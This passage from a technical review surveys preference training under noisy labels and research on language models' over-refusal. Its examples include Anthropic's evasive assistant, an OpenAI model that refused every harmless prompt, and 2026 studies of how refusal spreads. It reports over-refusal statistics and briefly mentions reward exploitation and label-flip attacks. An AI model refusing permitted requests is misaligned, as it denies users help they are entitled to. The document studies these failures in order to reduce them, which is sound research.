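loss = (1 − ε) L(A, B) + ε L(B, A)

Because of the plus sign, smoothing weakens the push on every pair by ε, and reverses it once the policy's confidence in the label exceeds 1 − ε. This guards against overconfidence but doesn't correct for flipped labels. In the example with a true preference of 0.9 and 20% flips, ordinary DPO moves the policy towards a preference of 0.74, and the corrected loss moves it towards 0.9. Smoothing moves it towards 0.64, because it lowers a preference that the flips had already lowered.

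Researchers sometimes confuse the smoothing loss with rDPO. *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives the smoothing formula under the name rDPO, so it is hard to know which loss produced the rDPO results in its comparison.

The corrected loss, rDPO, beat ordinary DPO and smoothing in its creators' own tests. They trained a small model to write positive film reviews after flipping 40% of the labels. On a scale where 1 is best, ordinary DPO reached 0.88, smoothing 0.83 and rDPO 0.99, the same as DPO with clean labels. They also trained Llama-2-7B on Anthropic's comparisons. They didn't know the true error rate of those labels, so they tested values of ε from 0.1 to 0.4 on a smaller model, and 0.1 worked best. With that setting, rDPO improved the larger model's win rate by 51% over its starting version, compared with 46% for DPO and 39%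 for smoothing.

Nishimori and colleagues found no advantage for rDPO over ordinary DPO. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on 20,000 pairs from Anthropic's dataset and, separately, on 20,000 from UltraFeedback, a collection of AI-graded answers to general instructions. They gave rDPO the true flip rate. With 40% of the labels flipped, rDPO's win rate on Anthropic's data was 79.7%, compared with 79.6% for DPO. On UltraFeedback, the rates were 55.2% for rDPO and 55.5% for DPO.

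Simulations in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, by Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), offer a possible explanation. They represented the true preferences as a list of numbers, so the researchers could measure errors in its direction and overall size separately. When labels were flipped at random, rDPO cut the total error from DPO's 0.63 to 0.41, but the error in direction was 0.383 for both. The correction brought the gaps closer to their proper size without improving the ranking. A developer might get much of the same benefit by lowering β or training for longer.

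### Losses that don't need the flip rate

Developers rarely know the flip rate, and some losses work without it. Let z be the amount by which the policy favours the answer marked as chosen. A loss ℓ is *symmetric* if ℓ(z) + ℓ(−z) always equals the same constant K. With random flips, the average loss is then

(1 − ε) ℓ(z) + ε ℓ(−z) = (1 − 2ε) ℓ(z) + εK

The flips multiply the loss by a positive number and add a constant, neither of which changes where its minimum is. With enough data, a policy that minimises the loss on noisy labels would therefore also minimise it on clean labels.

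One symmetric loss is the sigmoid loss, ℓ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^z). It never exceeds 1, and its slope approaches zero when the policy's ranking strongly contradicts a label, so flipped labels no longer produce the strongest corrections. The drawback of symmetry is that the loss recovers only the order of the answers, not the size of the gaps between them.

Nishimori and colleagues first tested several losses on pairs of handwritten digits, where the larger digit was usually labelled as preferred. A network trained on 10,000 pairs with the ordinary loss ranked 89.8% of new pairs correctly with no added label flips, 73.9% with 20% flips and 58.3% with 40%. With the sigmoid loss, the figures were 91.2%, 85.6% and 68.8%. The ordinary loss did much worse than the formula for unlimited data suggests, probably because the network trained on the same pairs a hundred times and memorised the flipped labels.

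The differences were smaller for language models. On UltraFeedback, DPO's win rate fell from 60.3% with no added label flips to 55.5% with 40%, while the sigmoid loss went from 63.3% to 60.7%. On Anthropic's data, DPO fell from 84.5% to 79.6% and the sigmoid loss from 85.8% to 82.1%. Since the sigmoid loss was already ahead without added flips, only part of its lead comes from handling noise better. The proof covers only errors that don't depend on the content of the pair, and the researchers acknowledge that real errors often do.

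### Estimating which labels are wrong

A more ambitious approach gives every pair its own flip probability. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, replace the single rate ε in the formula for q with a rate ε(x) that depends on the pair, and train the policy to predict the labels after flipping:

loss = −log[ (1 − ε(x)) p + ε(x)(1 − p) ]

Here p is the policy's estimate of the probability that the answer marked as chosen is better. When ε(x) is 0, this is ordinary DPO. When it is 0.5, the pair has no effect on training. Above 0.5, training favors the answer marked as rejected, as if someone had corrected the label.

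A small statistical model estimates ε(x) from how long the answers are, how predictable their text is, and how strongly the policy prefers one to the other. Training alternates between updating this model and updating the policy.

In the tests, Xu and colleagues flipped labels according to features of the pairs instead of at random. They trained a 1-billion-parameter model on a version of Anthropic's data in which the chosen answers are much better than the rejected ones. Flipping 10% of the labels cut DPO's win rate from 87% to 34%, while the new method stayed at 89%. With 40% of labels flipped, DPO ranked 59% of clean test pairs correctly and the new method ranked 99% correctly. A large drop in ranking accuracy doesn't always come with a large drop in win rate. On UltraFeedback, 40% flips reduced DPO's ranking accuracy almost to chance but its win rate only from 67% to 64%.

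These tests suited the method because its flip model used answer length, and the artificial flips depended on the same sort of features. A worker who objects to the word "kill" makes errors that depend on the prompt's wording, which the method doesn't use. It might still detect some of these errors, because refusals tend to be short. But if labels favour short answers on some prompts, the method has to distinguish workers' mistakes from their real preferences. The proof that the flip model learns the right pattern assumes that the policy already predicts the true preferences accurately.

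Luo and colleagues' method, RW-DPO, instead gives each pair a reliability weight between 0 and 1. At a weight of 1, training uses the label as given; at 0.5, it ignores the pair; and at 0, it reverses the label. Every weight starts at 1, and a penalty keeps it there unless the policy clearly contradicts the label.

Having only one label per pair limits how well any such method can work. Suppose a label is equally likely beforehand to be flipped or not. A detector given the true reward gap will still misclassify the label with probability 1 / (1 + e^|gap|), which is 12% for a gap of 2 and 50% for two equally good answers.

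In October 2026, Luo and colleagues compared these approaches on a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, using about 20,000 UltraFeedback pairs with some labels flipped at random. They used a reward model to compare each trained policy's answers to 2,000 prompts with those of a policy trained by ordinary DPO on the original labels. A score of 50 means the two policies did equally well. They gave rDPO and label smoothing the true flip rate. PLC-DPO, another recent method, mixes each pair with its reversed version in proportions that depend on how strongly the policy agrees with the label.

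| Method | No added flips | 10% flips | 20% flips | 30% flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 50.0 | 45.9 | 41.7 | 34.5 |
| Label smoothing | – | 43.9 | 36.6 | 29.9 |
| rDPO | – | 49.4 | 46.6 | 40.0 |
| PLC-DPO | 53.8 | 53.7 | 54.2 | 54.0 |
| RW-DPO | 52.8 | 53.4 | 53.7 | 55.1 |

Random flips clearly hurt ordinary DPO, and smoothing made things worse, as expected from the arithmetic. PLC-DPO and RW-DPO did no worse with the flips, but finding the flipped labels doesn't seem to be the main reason. PLC-DPO corrected right and wrong labels at the same rate, yet did as well as RW-DPO, which was more selective but still identified only about 30% of the flips. Both methods also beat DPO when no flips were added. This may be because UltraFeedback's original labels contain mistakes, or because it helps to train less hard on pairs whose labels are unlikely under the policy.

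### When the errors follow a pattern

All the flips in that comparison were random. Luo and colleagues also simulated flips that depended on a feature unrelated to the true preference, much like the word "kill" in the Python example. The error in the direction of the learned preferances was 0.153 with clean labels. With flipped labels, it rose to 0.591 for DPO and 0.592 for rDPO. RW-DPO had the lowest error of the methods tested, at 0.566, but this removed only about 6% of the increase caused by the flips.

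Patterned label errors are hard to correct. RW-DPO, for example, starts from an ordinary DPO policy and treats labels that contradict it as suspect. If biased labels have already taught that policy to refuse the Python question, RW-DPO will treat the correct labels as suspect. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that label flips tied to a feature can spoil the starting point their guarantees depend on.

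Deliberate tampering raises the same difficulty, since an attacker who can flip only a limited number of labels will choose the ones that do the most damage. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) presents a separate defence against such attacks because existing corrections mostly deal with random noise. For honest mistakes that follow a pattern, the more dependable remedy is probably to have different people relabel a sample of each kind of prompt with clearer instructions.

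### Why a good win rate can hide a safety problem

Most of these experiments measured general quality, such as the tone of film reviews, the accuracy of summaries, or the helpfulness of answers to ordinary instructions. Even when the training data included Anthropic's harmlessness comparisons, the main results were overall win rates and ranking accuracy, which don't separate over-refusal from under-refusal.

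A win rate can easily miss the kind of failure in the Python example. Suppose borderline prompts make up 5% of a test set, and a model that used to win half its comparisons on them now refuses them all and loses every time. Its overall win rate falls by just 2.5 points. In the October 2026 tests, RW-DPO's results at 30% flips varied by about that much between training runs that differed only in their random starting conditions.

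## Over-refusal caused by gaps and biases in the labels

A model can learn to refuse harmless requests even when nearly every label is right, if the data has many comparisons that favor refusing harmful requests but few that favor answering harmless ones. Anthropic's 2022 assistant and a 2024 OpenAI model both failed in roughly this way, and both companies attributed much of the problem to how they had collected their comparisons.

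### Evasive models at Anthropic

In Anthropic's red-teaming, each conversation continued from the reply that the worker had picked as more harmful. According to *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, this let workers draw out the most harmful behaviour they could, which suited Anthropic's other research on harmful behaviour. It was less suitable for training an assistant, because each choice made the conversation more harmful, and after the first turn the data rarely contained a good reply to a harmful request. A model could learn from this data what to avoid, but very little about how to respond instead.

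The models learned to refuse where the labels left gaps. A refusal such as "I can't answer that" contains nothing harmful, and a model only has to recognise a sensitive topic to produce one, whereas being helpful is much harder to learn. Early in the project, many of the trained models gave the same exaggerated response to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. Their harmlessness scores had reached the top of the range found in the training comparisons, while their helpfulness scores were still well inside it.

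The researchers wanted a model that explained what was wrong with a request and perhaps tried to talk the user out of it, which they called a "hostage negotiator". More comparisons of the same kind would probably not have produced one, because workers who look only for harm have little reason to mark down a flat refusal. The researchers partly fixed the problem by using more helpfulness prompts in reinforcement learning. They also advised others to have workers choose the better reply, though in early versions of the experiment some workers got confused when they had to provoke harmful replies and also pick the least harmful one.

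The balance between helpfulness and harmlessness data mattered less for larger models. Giving the harmlessness comparisons ten times as much weight cut accuracy on helpfulness by 7.4% in a reward model with 13 million parameters, but by only 1.5% in one with 52 billion. The larger models may have been better at separating harmful requests from reasonable ones.

*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) blames the workers' choices more directly, saying that the assistant often refused controversial questions because workers had rewarded evasive answers to harmful requests. It adds that one objectionable message could leave the assistant evasive for the rest of the conversation. The paper's new models, which learned harmlessness from AI labels based on written principles, were almost never evasive. But they also started from a different point in training, so the comparison doesn't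 isolate the effect of the labels.

A change in the test instructions provides some further evidence. Bai and colleagues told workers comparing the finished models that, if two replies were equally harmless, they should prefer the one that explained its objection. Under these instructions, the harmlessness scores of the model trained on the old harmlessness labels fell late in training, and its lead over a model trained only to be helpful was much smaller than in the earlier tests. The researchers suspect that it was becoming increasingly evasive, which the old instructions would not have penalised. Anthropic had also changed its supplier of workers, so the instructions may not explain the whole difference.

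### The OpenAI model that refused everything

Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) describe a clearer case in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*. They wrote a detailed policy on erotic content, hate speech, criminal advice and self-harm. For some requests, the policy required a *hard refusal*, a brief apology without a lecture. For users who wanted to harm themselves, it required a *soft refusal*, which acknowledges their feelings and encourages them to seek help. The model was supposed to answer harmless requests, including borderline ones.

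The labellers had spent several months on similar prompts under similar instructions. For each prompt, they generated four answers, rated them from 1 to 7 and supplied an ideal one. In the training set, 2,679 prompts called for a hard refusal, 2,679 for an answer and 513 for a soft refusal. The resulting comparisons made up about 1% of the reward model's data, and the rest were helpfulness comparisons with no unsafe requests.

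The first model trained on this data refused every harmless prompt in the evaluation set. It also got a perfect safety score.

The over-refusal came from the low-rated answers. The researchers had asked for varied answers but hadn't specified how many harmless prompts should have a refusal among them, and only a third did. As a result, roughly 890 prompts showed a refusal as a bad answer, while three times as many (2,679) showed one as the best answer.

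This could happen even if every rating was correct, because when all four answers to a harmless prompt try to help, their ratings contain no evidence about refusing. The helpfulness comparisons could not reliably supply that evidence either, because their labellers never had to decide whether a request was safe. So most of what the reward model learned about refusals came from cases where refusing was right. Mu and colleagues later found that, on harmless prompts, its average score for refusals was almost as high as for helpful answers.

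A near-tie doesn't fully explain why the model always refused. If refusing and answering earned exactly the same reward, the best policy would keep its original mix of the two. The harmful prompts probably added to the incentive to refuse. Suppose a model loses 4 points for answering a harmful prompt and 0.2 for refusing a harmless one. With equal numbers of each, always answering loses an average of 2 points per prompt, while always refusing loses 0.1. Learning to tell the prompts apart would save only that remaining 0.1, a weak incentive to learn a difficult distinction. Refusing is also safer when an attempted answer might turn out badly. The researchers say only that the near-tie made the reward easier to exploit.

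To fix this, the researchers replaced one of the less-than-ideal answers to each harmless prompt with a refusal from a list of about 50. Refusals then lost on harmless prompts about as often as they won on harmful ones. In the example, if this raised the penalty for a wrong refusal from 0.2 to 3, a model that always refused would lose 1.5 points per prompt. The retrained model no longer refused everything, but it still refused about 15% of harmless prompts.

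Developers can check a reward model for over-refusal before they use it to train a policy. *RewardBench* (2024) gives a reward model an answer and a refusal to the same prompt and checks which one scores higher. Qwen1.5-14B-Chat, a chat model that can also serve as a reward model through the DPO formula, ranked the answer higher on only 42% of XSTest's harmless prompts, and the refusal higher on 81% of the harmful ones. UltraRM-13B tended to favor answers, and ranked the correct response higher on 95% of harmless prompts and 66% of harmful ones. ArmoRM, the best-scoring open model at the time, scored 87% and 100%, so both biases were already avoidable.

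### Replacing ratings with rules

Mu and colleagues propose putting the written instructions directly into the reward instead of first turning them into comparisons. They break the governing policy into *propositions*, yes-or-no statements about an answer, such as whether it contains an apology, criticises the user or states that the model can't comply. In their experience, language models judge narrow statements more accurately than they rate a whole answer against a long policy.

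For each proposition, a judge reads the prompt and the answer and outputs "yes" or "no". The probability of "yes" becomes a number between 0 and 1, called a *feature*. Rules then combine the propositions into five grades, from ideal to disallowed. An ideal hard refusal, for instance, apologises and declines without adding anything else. Multiplying the probabilities of the relevant propositions and rescaling the results gives a probability for each grade, which adds five more features. The total reward is

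R(x, y) = r(x, y) + w₁φ₁(x, y) + … + w_Nφ_N(x, y)

Here r is the score from a reward model trained only on helpfulness, each φ is a feature and each w is its weight. N is between 18 and 23, depending on the kind of response the prompt calls for.

To set the weights, the researchers had a language model write four answers of known quality to each prompt. For a harmful prompt, these might be an ideal refusal, two flawed refusals and an answer with the forbidden content. The correct ranking follows from the policy, so nobody has to label it. For each pair in which A should rank above B, training lowers

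loss = max(0, 1 + R(x, B) − R(x, A))

This *hinge loss* is 3 when A scores 2 points below the other answer, 1 when they tie, and 0 once A scores at least 1 point higher. Suppose the helpfulness model gives bomb-making instructions a score of 2.0 and a short refusal 1.2. If the only feature that differs is whether the answer refuses, its weight must reach 1.8 to put the refusal 1 point ahead and bring the loss to zero. The Bradley-Terry loss never quite reaches zero, so it would keep pushing the weight up. The hinge loss stops at 1.8, which preserves more of the helpfulness model's influence. OpenAI's *Improving Model Safety Behavior with Rule-Based Rewards* describes the aim as enforcing the safety preferences without changing the score more than necessary.

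Fitting so few weights takes a couple of minutes on a laptop, and about 300 prompts for each kind of response are enough. People labelled only 518 answers, which the researchers used to tune the judge's instructions.

With this method, a missing comparison matters much less. When the policy refuses a harmless prompt during training, the judge can detect the refusal and the reward drops, even if the labelled data contains no comparison like it. However, this depends on the prompt being correctly classified as harmless, and a mistake in classification rewards the wrong behaviour every time the prompt comes up. The researchers assigned each prompt its correct kind of response automatically, and human labellers disagreed with 15% of the prompts marked for an answer and 10% of those marked for a hard refusal.

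### How the rules compared with human labels

Members of the research team rated answers from three models without knowing which model wrote each answer. They judged that 283 of the prompts were harmless and 70 called for a hard refusal.

| Training | Unsafe content avoided | Over-refusal avoided |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness data only | 93.6% | 98.1% |
| With human safety labels, after the repair | 100% | 84.7% |
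| With rules | 97.3% | 97.0% |

The rules restored most of the harmless answers that the human labels had suppressed, but they also let through a little unsafe content. All three models did about equally well on general tests of knowledge and reasoning.

Mu and colleagues combine the two columns into an F1 score, the harmonic mean. The model trained with rules scores 97.1, the one trained only on helpfulness data 95.8, and the one trained on human labels 91.7. It is hard to accept a ranking that puts a model with no safety data above one that never produced unsafe content. This may be partly because the first column appears to include answers to harmless prompts, which rarely contain anything unsafe. On 790 unsafe prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, the helpfulness-only model avoided unsafe content 69% of the time, compared with 96% for the model trained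 with rules and 99.8% for the one trained on human labels. Llama Guard 2, a separate safety classifier, put the models in the same order but gave the helpfulness-only model a higher score, 86%.

The human-label model refused only 4.5% of the 198 XSTest prompts it was tested on. In the human evaluation, it refused about 15% of the harmless prompts, most of which were those same XSTest prompts. If it refused XSTest prompts at the same rate in both tests, it refused around 40% of the other harmless prompts, which came from WildChat messages that an automatic filter had flagged as unsafe. This rough estimate suggests that a model can do well on XSTest's short questions and still refuse many harmless requests from real users.

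The rules can also correct a reward model that already favours refusals. In tests on a smaller model, adding them to the reward model trained on human safety labels raised the share of harmless prompts that the model answered from 75% to 92%.

It is less clear that rules are better than human labels in general. The researchers had made only one quick repair to the human data, and another round of collection might have closed much of the gap. The rules also didn't remove the trade-off between safety and over-refusal. When the researchers used more harmful prompts and fewer harmless ones in reinforcement learning, the resulting model was safer but refused more.

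### Weak judges bring the refusals back

The researchers tried judges of four sizes. The largest was comparable in size to GPT-4, and the others used about 0.5%, 0.1% and 0.001% as much training compute. The last two columns show how often a flawed answer received a higher total reward than the ideal one.

| Judge | Propositions judged correctly | Errors on prompts calling for a hard refusal | Errors on harmless prompts |
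|---|---|---|---|
| Extra small | 43.8% | 5.2% | 32.7% |
| Small | 68.1% | 0.9% | 17.3% |
| Medium | 74.8% | 0.6% | 5.4% |
| Large | 93.6% | 0.3% | 1.5% |

Policies trained with weaker judges refused more harmless prompts but were about as safe. The judges' errors may explain this. Even with the smallest judge, the reward usually ranked the ideal refusal first on harmful prompts, but on harmless prompts it favoured a flawed answer almost a third of the time. The reward again encouraged refusing most reliably, this time because the judge was poor rather than because the comparisons had a gap.

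A complete, accurate answer may be harder to recognise than a short apology. Even the large judge correctly judged whether an answer fully complied only 83% of the time, compared with 98% for whether it stated an inability to comply.

Average accuracy is an imperfect guide to whether a judge is good enough. The medium judge was right only 29% of the time about whether an answer stated an inability to comply, which is worse than guessing, yet its reward made few ranking errors. The fitted weights could probably compensate, because a judge that is usually wrong about a yes-or-no question is still informative if its answers are reversed. The accuracy figures may also be somewhat too high, because the researchers measured accuracy on the same 518 answers they used to tune the judge's instructions.

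### Biased and outdated ratings

Vague instructions can also bias the ratings. In one of OpenAI's experiments, some labellers introduced a systematic error by favouring replies about self-harm that gave a US suicide hotline number, which is no use to someone in another country. This bias affected what the model said when it declined, rather than how often it declined. Mu and colleagues warn that labellers who have to rely on their own judgement can also make a model too cautious or judgmental. Under their rules, an ideal soft refusal gently encourages the user to seek help but doesn't include specific resources such as links.

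Labels can also go out of date. A smaller model trained on older safety labels answered only 80% of harmless prompts, and none of its hard refusals had the style that the newer policy required. Those labels may have been correct when people made them. Adding the rules raised the share of harmless prompts answered to 91% and the share of hard refusals in the required style to 75%.

When a policy changes, developers who rely on human labels have to rate old answers again or collect new ones, while those who use rules only need to edit them and do a quick refit. OpenAI reports using rule-based rewards since GPT-4 launched, but it has since shifted its training from a strict choice between refusing and complying to making the answer itself safe.

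### Limits of the rules

The automated safety test used the same propositions as the training reward, so a model that had learned to exploit the judge's blind spots could have scored well on both. To reduce this risk, the researchers tested on new prompts, left out the fitted weights, and added outside classifiers and human ratings. The overlap doesn't seem to have inflated the results, since the automated test gave the model trained with rules 94.0% for avoiding unsafe content and 95.0% for avoiding over-refusal, both lower than the human ratings. However, the human raters belonged to the team that had developed the method and knew its policy very well.

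Mu and colleagues also acknowledge that rules work best when people can break the desired behaviour down into simple checks. Checking whether a reply contains an apology is easy, but writing rules for a good essay is much harder. Replacing labellers with a judge also reduces human oversight and could amplify the judge's biases, so they suggest using rules alongside human data.

*Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) later applied the approach to some of these harder tasks, using lists of criteria to train models on medical and scientific questions. It found that a language model writes better criteria when it has a reference answer. Lambert gives example instructions for writing a list of separate, weighted criteria that a judge can apply consistently.

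*Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) uses a much simpler check for over-refusal. For harmless prompts, it averages the score from a helpfulness reward model with a judge's verdict on whether the reply is a refusal. The judge's instructions describe refusals as direct statements such as "I'm sorry, I can't do that". A reply that politely changes the subject might pass this check, and then only the helpfulness score would lower its reward.

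## Over-refusal that appears even when the labels are correct

A model can refuse a harmless question because it learned to refuse a harmful one. Teaching it to decline the murder question changes parameters that it also uses for the Python question, so the refusal can spread even when every label is right. Several research groups studied this effect in 2026, and each proposed a different remedy. They used models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters, much smaller than those of leading developers, so their results are more useful for understanding how refusal spreads than for estimating how often current products refuse.

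Most of these experiments build on *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (2023), in which Bianchi and colleagues mixed refusals of harmful requests into ordinary instruction data. Making refusals about 5% of the examples was often enough for a model to respond safely to about 95% of harmful prompts, but the tuned models also refused some harmless requests. Their method is supervised fine-tuning, so the data contains no preference pairs, and the labels are correct as long as every refusal answers a request that the model should refuse.

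### How one refusal affects other prompts

In *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) repeated the recipe with 20,000 ordinary examples and 1,000 harmful prompts from Anthropic's dataset, for which GPT-4o wrote safe responses. Their two larger models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, gave safe responses to more than 90% of harmful test prompts but refused more than 20% of borderline prompts.

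Their explanation rests on the *gradient*, a list of numbers showing how to change each parameter to raise the probability of a given answer fastest. Write g(x) for the gradient of log π(refusal | x). Training the model to refuse prompt x moves the parameters a small distance η along g(x), which changes the probability of refusing another prompt x′ by approximately

change in log π(refusal | x′) ≈ η g(x′) · g(x)

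The dot product multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. It is large when both refusals require similar parameter changes and close to zero when they involve different parameters. If the Python question's gradient is similar to the murder question's, training the model to refuse one also trains it to refuse the other.

Lu and colleagues estimated a related measure of similarity for the first token of the reply, which largely determines whether a refusal follows. They compared 25 prompts of each kind: harmful, borderline and ordinary. Harmful and borderline prompts were very similar by this measure, and fine-tuning barely changed that. Partway through training, the model had about a 10% probability of refusing even a question about how hurricanes form.

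This evidence is only correlational, and it is probably inflated because the harmful and borderline prompts both came from XSTest, which deliberately words them alike. The measure also ignores sign, so it shows how strongly two prompts affect each other but not whether refusal becomes more or less likely.

The remedy provides a better test. Before the usual fine-tuning, Lu and colleagues added a *contrastive* stage, which pushes apart the model's internal representations of harmful and borderline prompts and pulls together those of prompts of the same kind. This stage used 500 harmful prompts and XSTest's 250 harmless ones. For comparison, they also tried adding harmless XSTest prompts, with answers, to the ordinary training data. The last column of the table shows the average refusal rate on four other sets of borderline prompts.

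| Model | Training | Unsafe replies to harmful prompts | XSTest refusals | Refusals on other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Standard recipe | 28% | 27% | 23% |
| | XSTest answers added | 23% | 25% | 23% |
| | Contrastive stage added | 19% | 2% | 12% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Standard recipe | 5% | 34% | 28% |
| | XSTest answers added | 5% | 26% | 23% |
| | Contrastive stage added | 6% | 7% | 12% |
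| Llama-3-8B | Standard recipe | 7% | 21% | 18% |
| | XSTest answers added | 9% | 16% | 18% |
| | Contrastive stage added | 9% | 7% | 9% |

The 7-billion-parameter model still refused 26% of XSTest's harmless prompts after training on answers to them, so correct labels on those prompts weren't enough to prevent over-refusal. There may have been too few of them to matter among more than 20,000 other examples. Because the models had trained on these prompts, the XSTest column can't be used to judge how well the remedy generalises.

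The contrastive stage roughly halved refusals on the other sets, and the similarity between harmful and borderline prompts fell as intended. This is causal evidence that the extra stage works, but weaker evidence for the explanation, because the stage also gives the model explicit information about which prompts are harmful. The stage also lowered Llama's accuracy on a set of hard science questions from 56% to 51%, and a judge slightly preferred the standard version's replies for both larger models.

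### Harmless phrases that become cues

In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) studied which parts of a harmful training prompt lead a model to refuse other prompts. One example asks for help making a fake testimonial video with actors posing as customers. Making a video, promoting a product and asking for help are all harmless, but the model is trained to refuse a prompt that contains them. Xue and colleagues call these harmless cues *refusal triggers*.

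To isolate them, the researchers had GPT-4o remove the harmful intent from each training prompt and keep the rest. For example, a request to break into a filing cabinet and steal documents became one about opening the cabinet legally. If GPT-4o refused to answer the new version, they repeated the process. They then fine-tuned models that other developers had modified to rarely refuse.

Before training, one such version of Llama 3 refused 4% of the rewritten prompts. After training on a mixture that gave harmful examples a weight of 0.2 and ordinary ones 0.8, it refused 71% of them, and 45% of looser rewrites, which left out details such as the cabinet. When the researchers trained on harmful examples alone, the refusal rate was 100%, but this is weak evidence about triggers because a model trained only on refusals learns to refuse almost everything.

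Their remedy pairs the rewritten prompts with helpful answers for training. They compared 248 of these matched examples with about 22,000 from Alpaca, a general instruction dataset. The figures below are average refusal rates on five sets of harmless prompts and average answer rates on three sets of harmful ones. "Prefilled" means that the training refusals followed a few words of agreement, to teach the model to refuse even after it has started to comply.

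| Model and training | Error | Before | Generic data | Matched data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, ordinary fine-tuning | Harmless refused | 6.5% | 89.6% | 28.5% |
| | Harmful answered | 83.4% | 0.5% | 4.4% |
| Qwen2.5, ordinary fine-tuning | Harmless refused | 3.9% | 67.5% | 28.5% |
| | Harmful answered | 85.5% | 0.3% | 3.2% |
| Llama 2, prefilled fine-tuning | Harmless refused | 13.8% | 57.3% | 22.2% |
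| | Harmful answered | 48.7% | 7.2% | 12.0% |
| Llama 3, reinforcement learning | Harmless refused | 6.5% | 34.9% | 16.2% |
| | Harmful answered | 83.4% | 2.8% | 13.3% |

The models have 7 or 8 billion parameters. Ordinary fine-tuning raised Llama 3's refusal rate on Koala, a set of everyday requests, from 5% to 21%. Matched data cut over-refusal by more than half in every setting but also made harmful answers more common. Xue and colleagues write that it made refusals rarer than they were before fine-tuning, which is inconsistent with their own figures. Their combined score is also unreliable, since the same model before fine-tuning, with the same results, scores 89.95 in one table and 70.72 in another.

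The benefit may be smaller than the comparison with generic data suggests. After training on 22,000 ordinary examples, Llama 3 refused 96% of school maths problems. Lu and colleagues used a similar mixture, but their models still answered most borderline prompts, so the training here may have given the refusals unusually high weight.

A smaller test provides more convincing, causal evidence because the researchers varied how closely the harmless examples resembled the harmful ones. When they replaced the matched prompts with progressively looser rewrites, refusals on Koala rose from 21% to 55% and then 60%, while the share of harmful requests answered on one test fell from 8% to about 4%. The looser rewrites were also vaguer, though, which could account for some of the difference.

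### When training includes the right answers

In *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026) asked why refusals persist when the training data includes many correctly answered borderline prompts. Their 500 examples were 200 harmful prompts with refusals, 200 ordinary prompts with answers and 100 borderline prompts with answers. They used chat models with 7 and 13 billion parameters that had already had safety training.

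For a borderline prompt x, define the refusal margin as

m = log π(refusal | x) − log π(answer | x)

The margin is positive when the model prefers the refusal. Let h be the average gradient of the loss on the harmful examples, so that a training step changes the parameters by −ηh. Let g_r and g_a be the gradients of the loss −log π for the refusal and the answer to the borderline prompt. Since m is the answer's loss minus the refusal's loss, its gradient is g_a − g_r. For a small step, the change in the margin is therefore

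Δm ≈ −η (g_a − g_r) · h = η (g_r − g_a) · h

A step on harmful examples makes the model more likely to refuse the borderline prompt whenever g_r · h is greater than g_a · h. Suppose g_r · h is 3, g_a · h is 1 and η is 0.01. One step then raises the margin by 0.02, which increases the odds of refusing over answering by 2%. A hundred steps would raise the margin by 2 and multiply the odds by 7.4 if nothing offset them.

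Chen and colleagues found that the gradients of harmful examples are concentrated in a few directions, which they call the *refusal subspace*. They split (g_r − g_a) · h into a part A inside this subspace and a part R outside it. According to their proposition, the margin rises if A is greater than |R| and the step is small enough.

The proposition follows from simple algebra, so the only empirical question is whether its condition holds. It also assumes a plain gradient step on harmful examples alone. Real training includes harmless examples that push the other way, and the usual optimiser rescales the step for each parameter.

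Across the three models and five rounds of training, the condition held for 70% to 84% of held-out borderline prompts. The researchers also took training steps on harmful examples and compared the resulting changes in the margin with the predicted ones. The rank correlations were only 0.24 to 0.37, so the formula captures a real tendency but leaves most of the variation between prompts unexplained. The researchers don't claim this effect is the only cause of over-refusal.

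In full training, the correct answers outweighed the pull towards refusal. For the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, fine-tuning lowered the average margin from 0.215 to −0.093. Correct answers may have helped so much more here because borderline prompts made up a fifth of the training data. The share would be about 1% in Lu and colleagues' data if they added all 250 of theirs.

To reduce the remaining refusals, Chen and colleagues compute the gradient for each borderline answer and remove the part that lies in the refusal subspace. They don't change the gradients of harmful examples. The full method, called GOAL, adds a contrastive loss like that of Lu and colleagues. The table gives the average refusal rate on five sets of borderline prompts.

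| Model | Before | Ordinary fine-tuning | Projection only | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 28.3% | 24.0% | 17.2% | 14.3% |
| Llama 2 7B | 38.1% | 14.5% | 12.6% | 9.1% |
| Llama 2 13B | 40.0% | 16.0% | 13.2% | 10.3% |

The full method led to unsafe replies on 1.2%, 1.4% and 0.2% of 516 direct harmful requests, compared with 2.3%, 2.1% and 0.2% for ordinary fine-tuning. Three people also rated 200 of the smaller Llama's replies to borderline prompts and judged 76% to be both correct and helpful, up from 66.5% with ordinary fine-tuning, so the method wasn't just replacing refusals with poor answers.

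Projection clearly reduces over-refusal, since the comparison changes nothing else. But this doesn't directly test the proposition, which is about the pull from harmful examples. Projection leaves that pull unchanged and alters the push from the borderline answers. Chen and colleagues justify projection with a separate condition, that part of the push towards an answer also favours refusing, which held for 70% to 76% of prompts.

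A more direct test is to give the harmful examples less weight in training. When the researchers halved that weight for the smaller Llama, average refusals of borderline prompts fell from 14.5% to 12.5%, which suggests that the harmful examples cause some over-refusal. But unsafe replies to direct requests rose from 2.1% to 12.2%. Projection reduced refusals almost as much without that rise in unsafe replies.

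### The wording of the refusal

The remedies so far change which prompts the model is trained on or how it learns from them. *Refuse without Refusal* (Kim and Kim, 2026) kept the prompts and labels the same and changed only the wording of the safe responses. These responses typically begin with a stock statement, such as an apology and "I can't help with that", and then give reasons. Kim and Kim used another language model to produce versions with only the statement, only the reasons, or both.

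They trained four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on 1,024 ordinary examples and 256 harmful prompts from the *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* data. These models had not been through any instruction training, so earlier safety training couldn't affect the results. The table shows how often two of the models refused harmless XSTest prompts and how often they complied with malicious instructions. The judge counted partial refusals as refusals.

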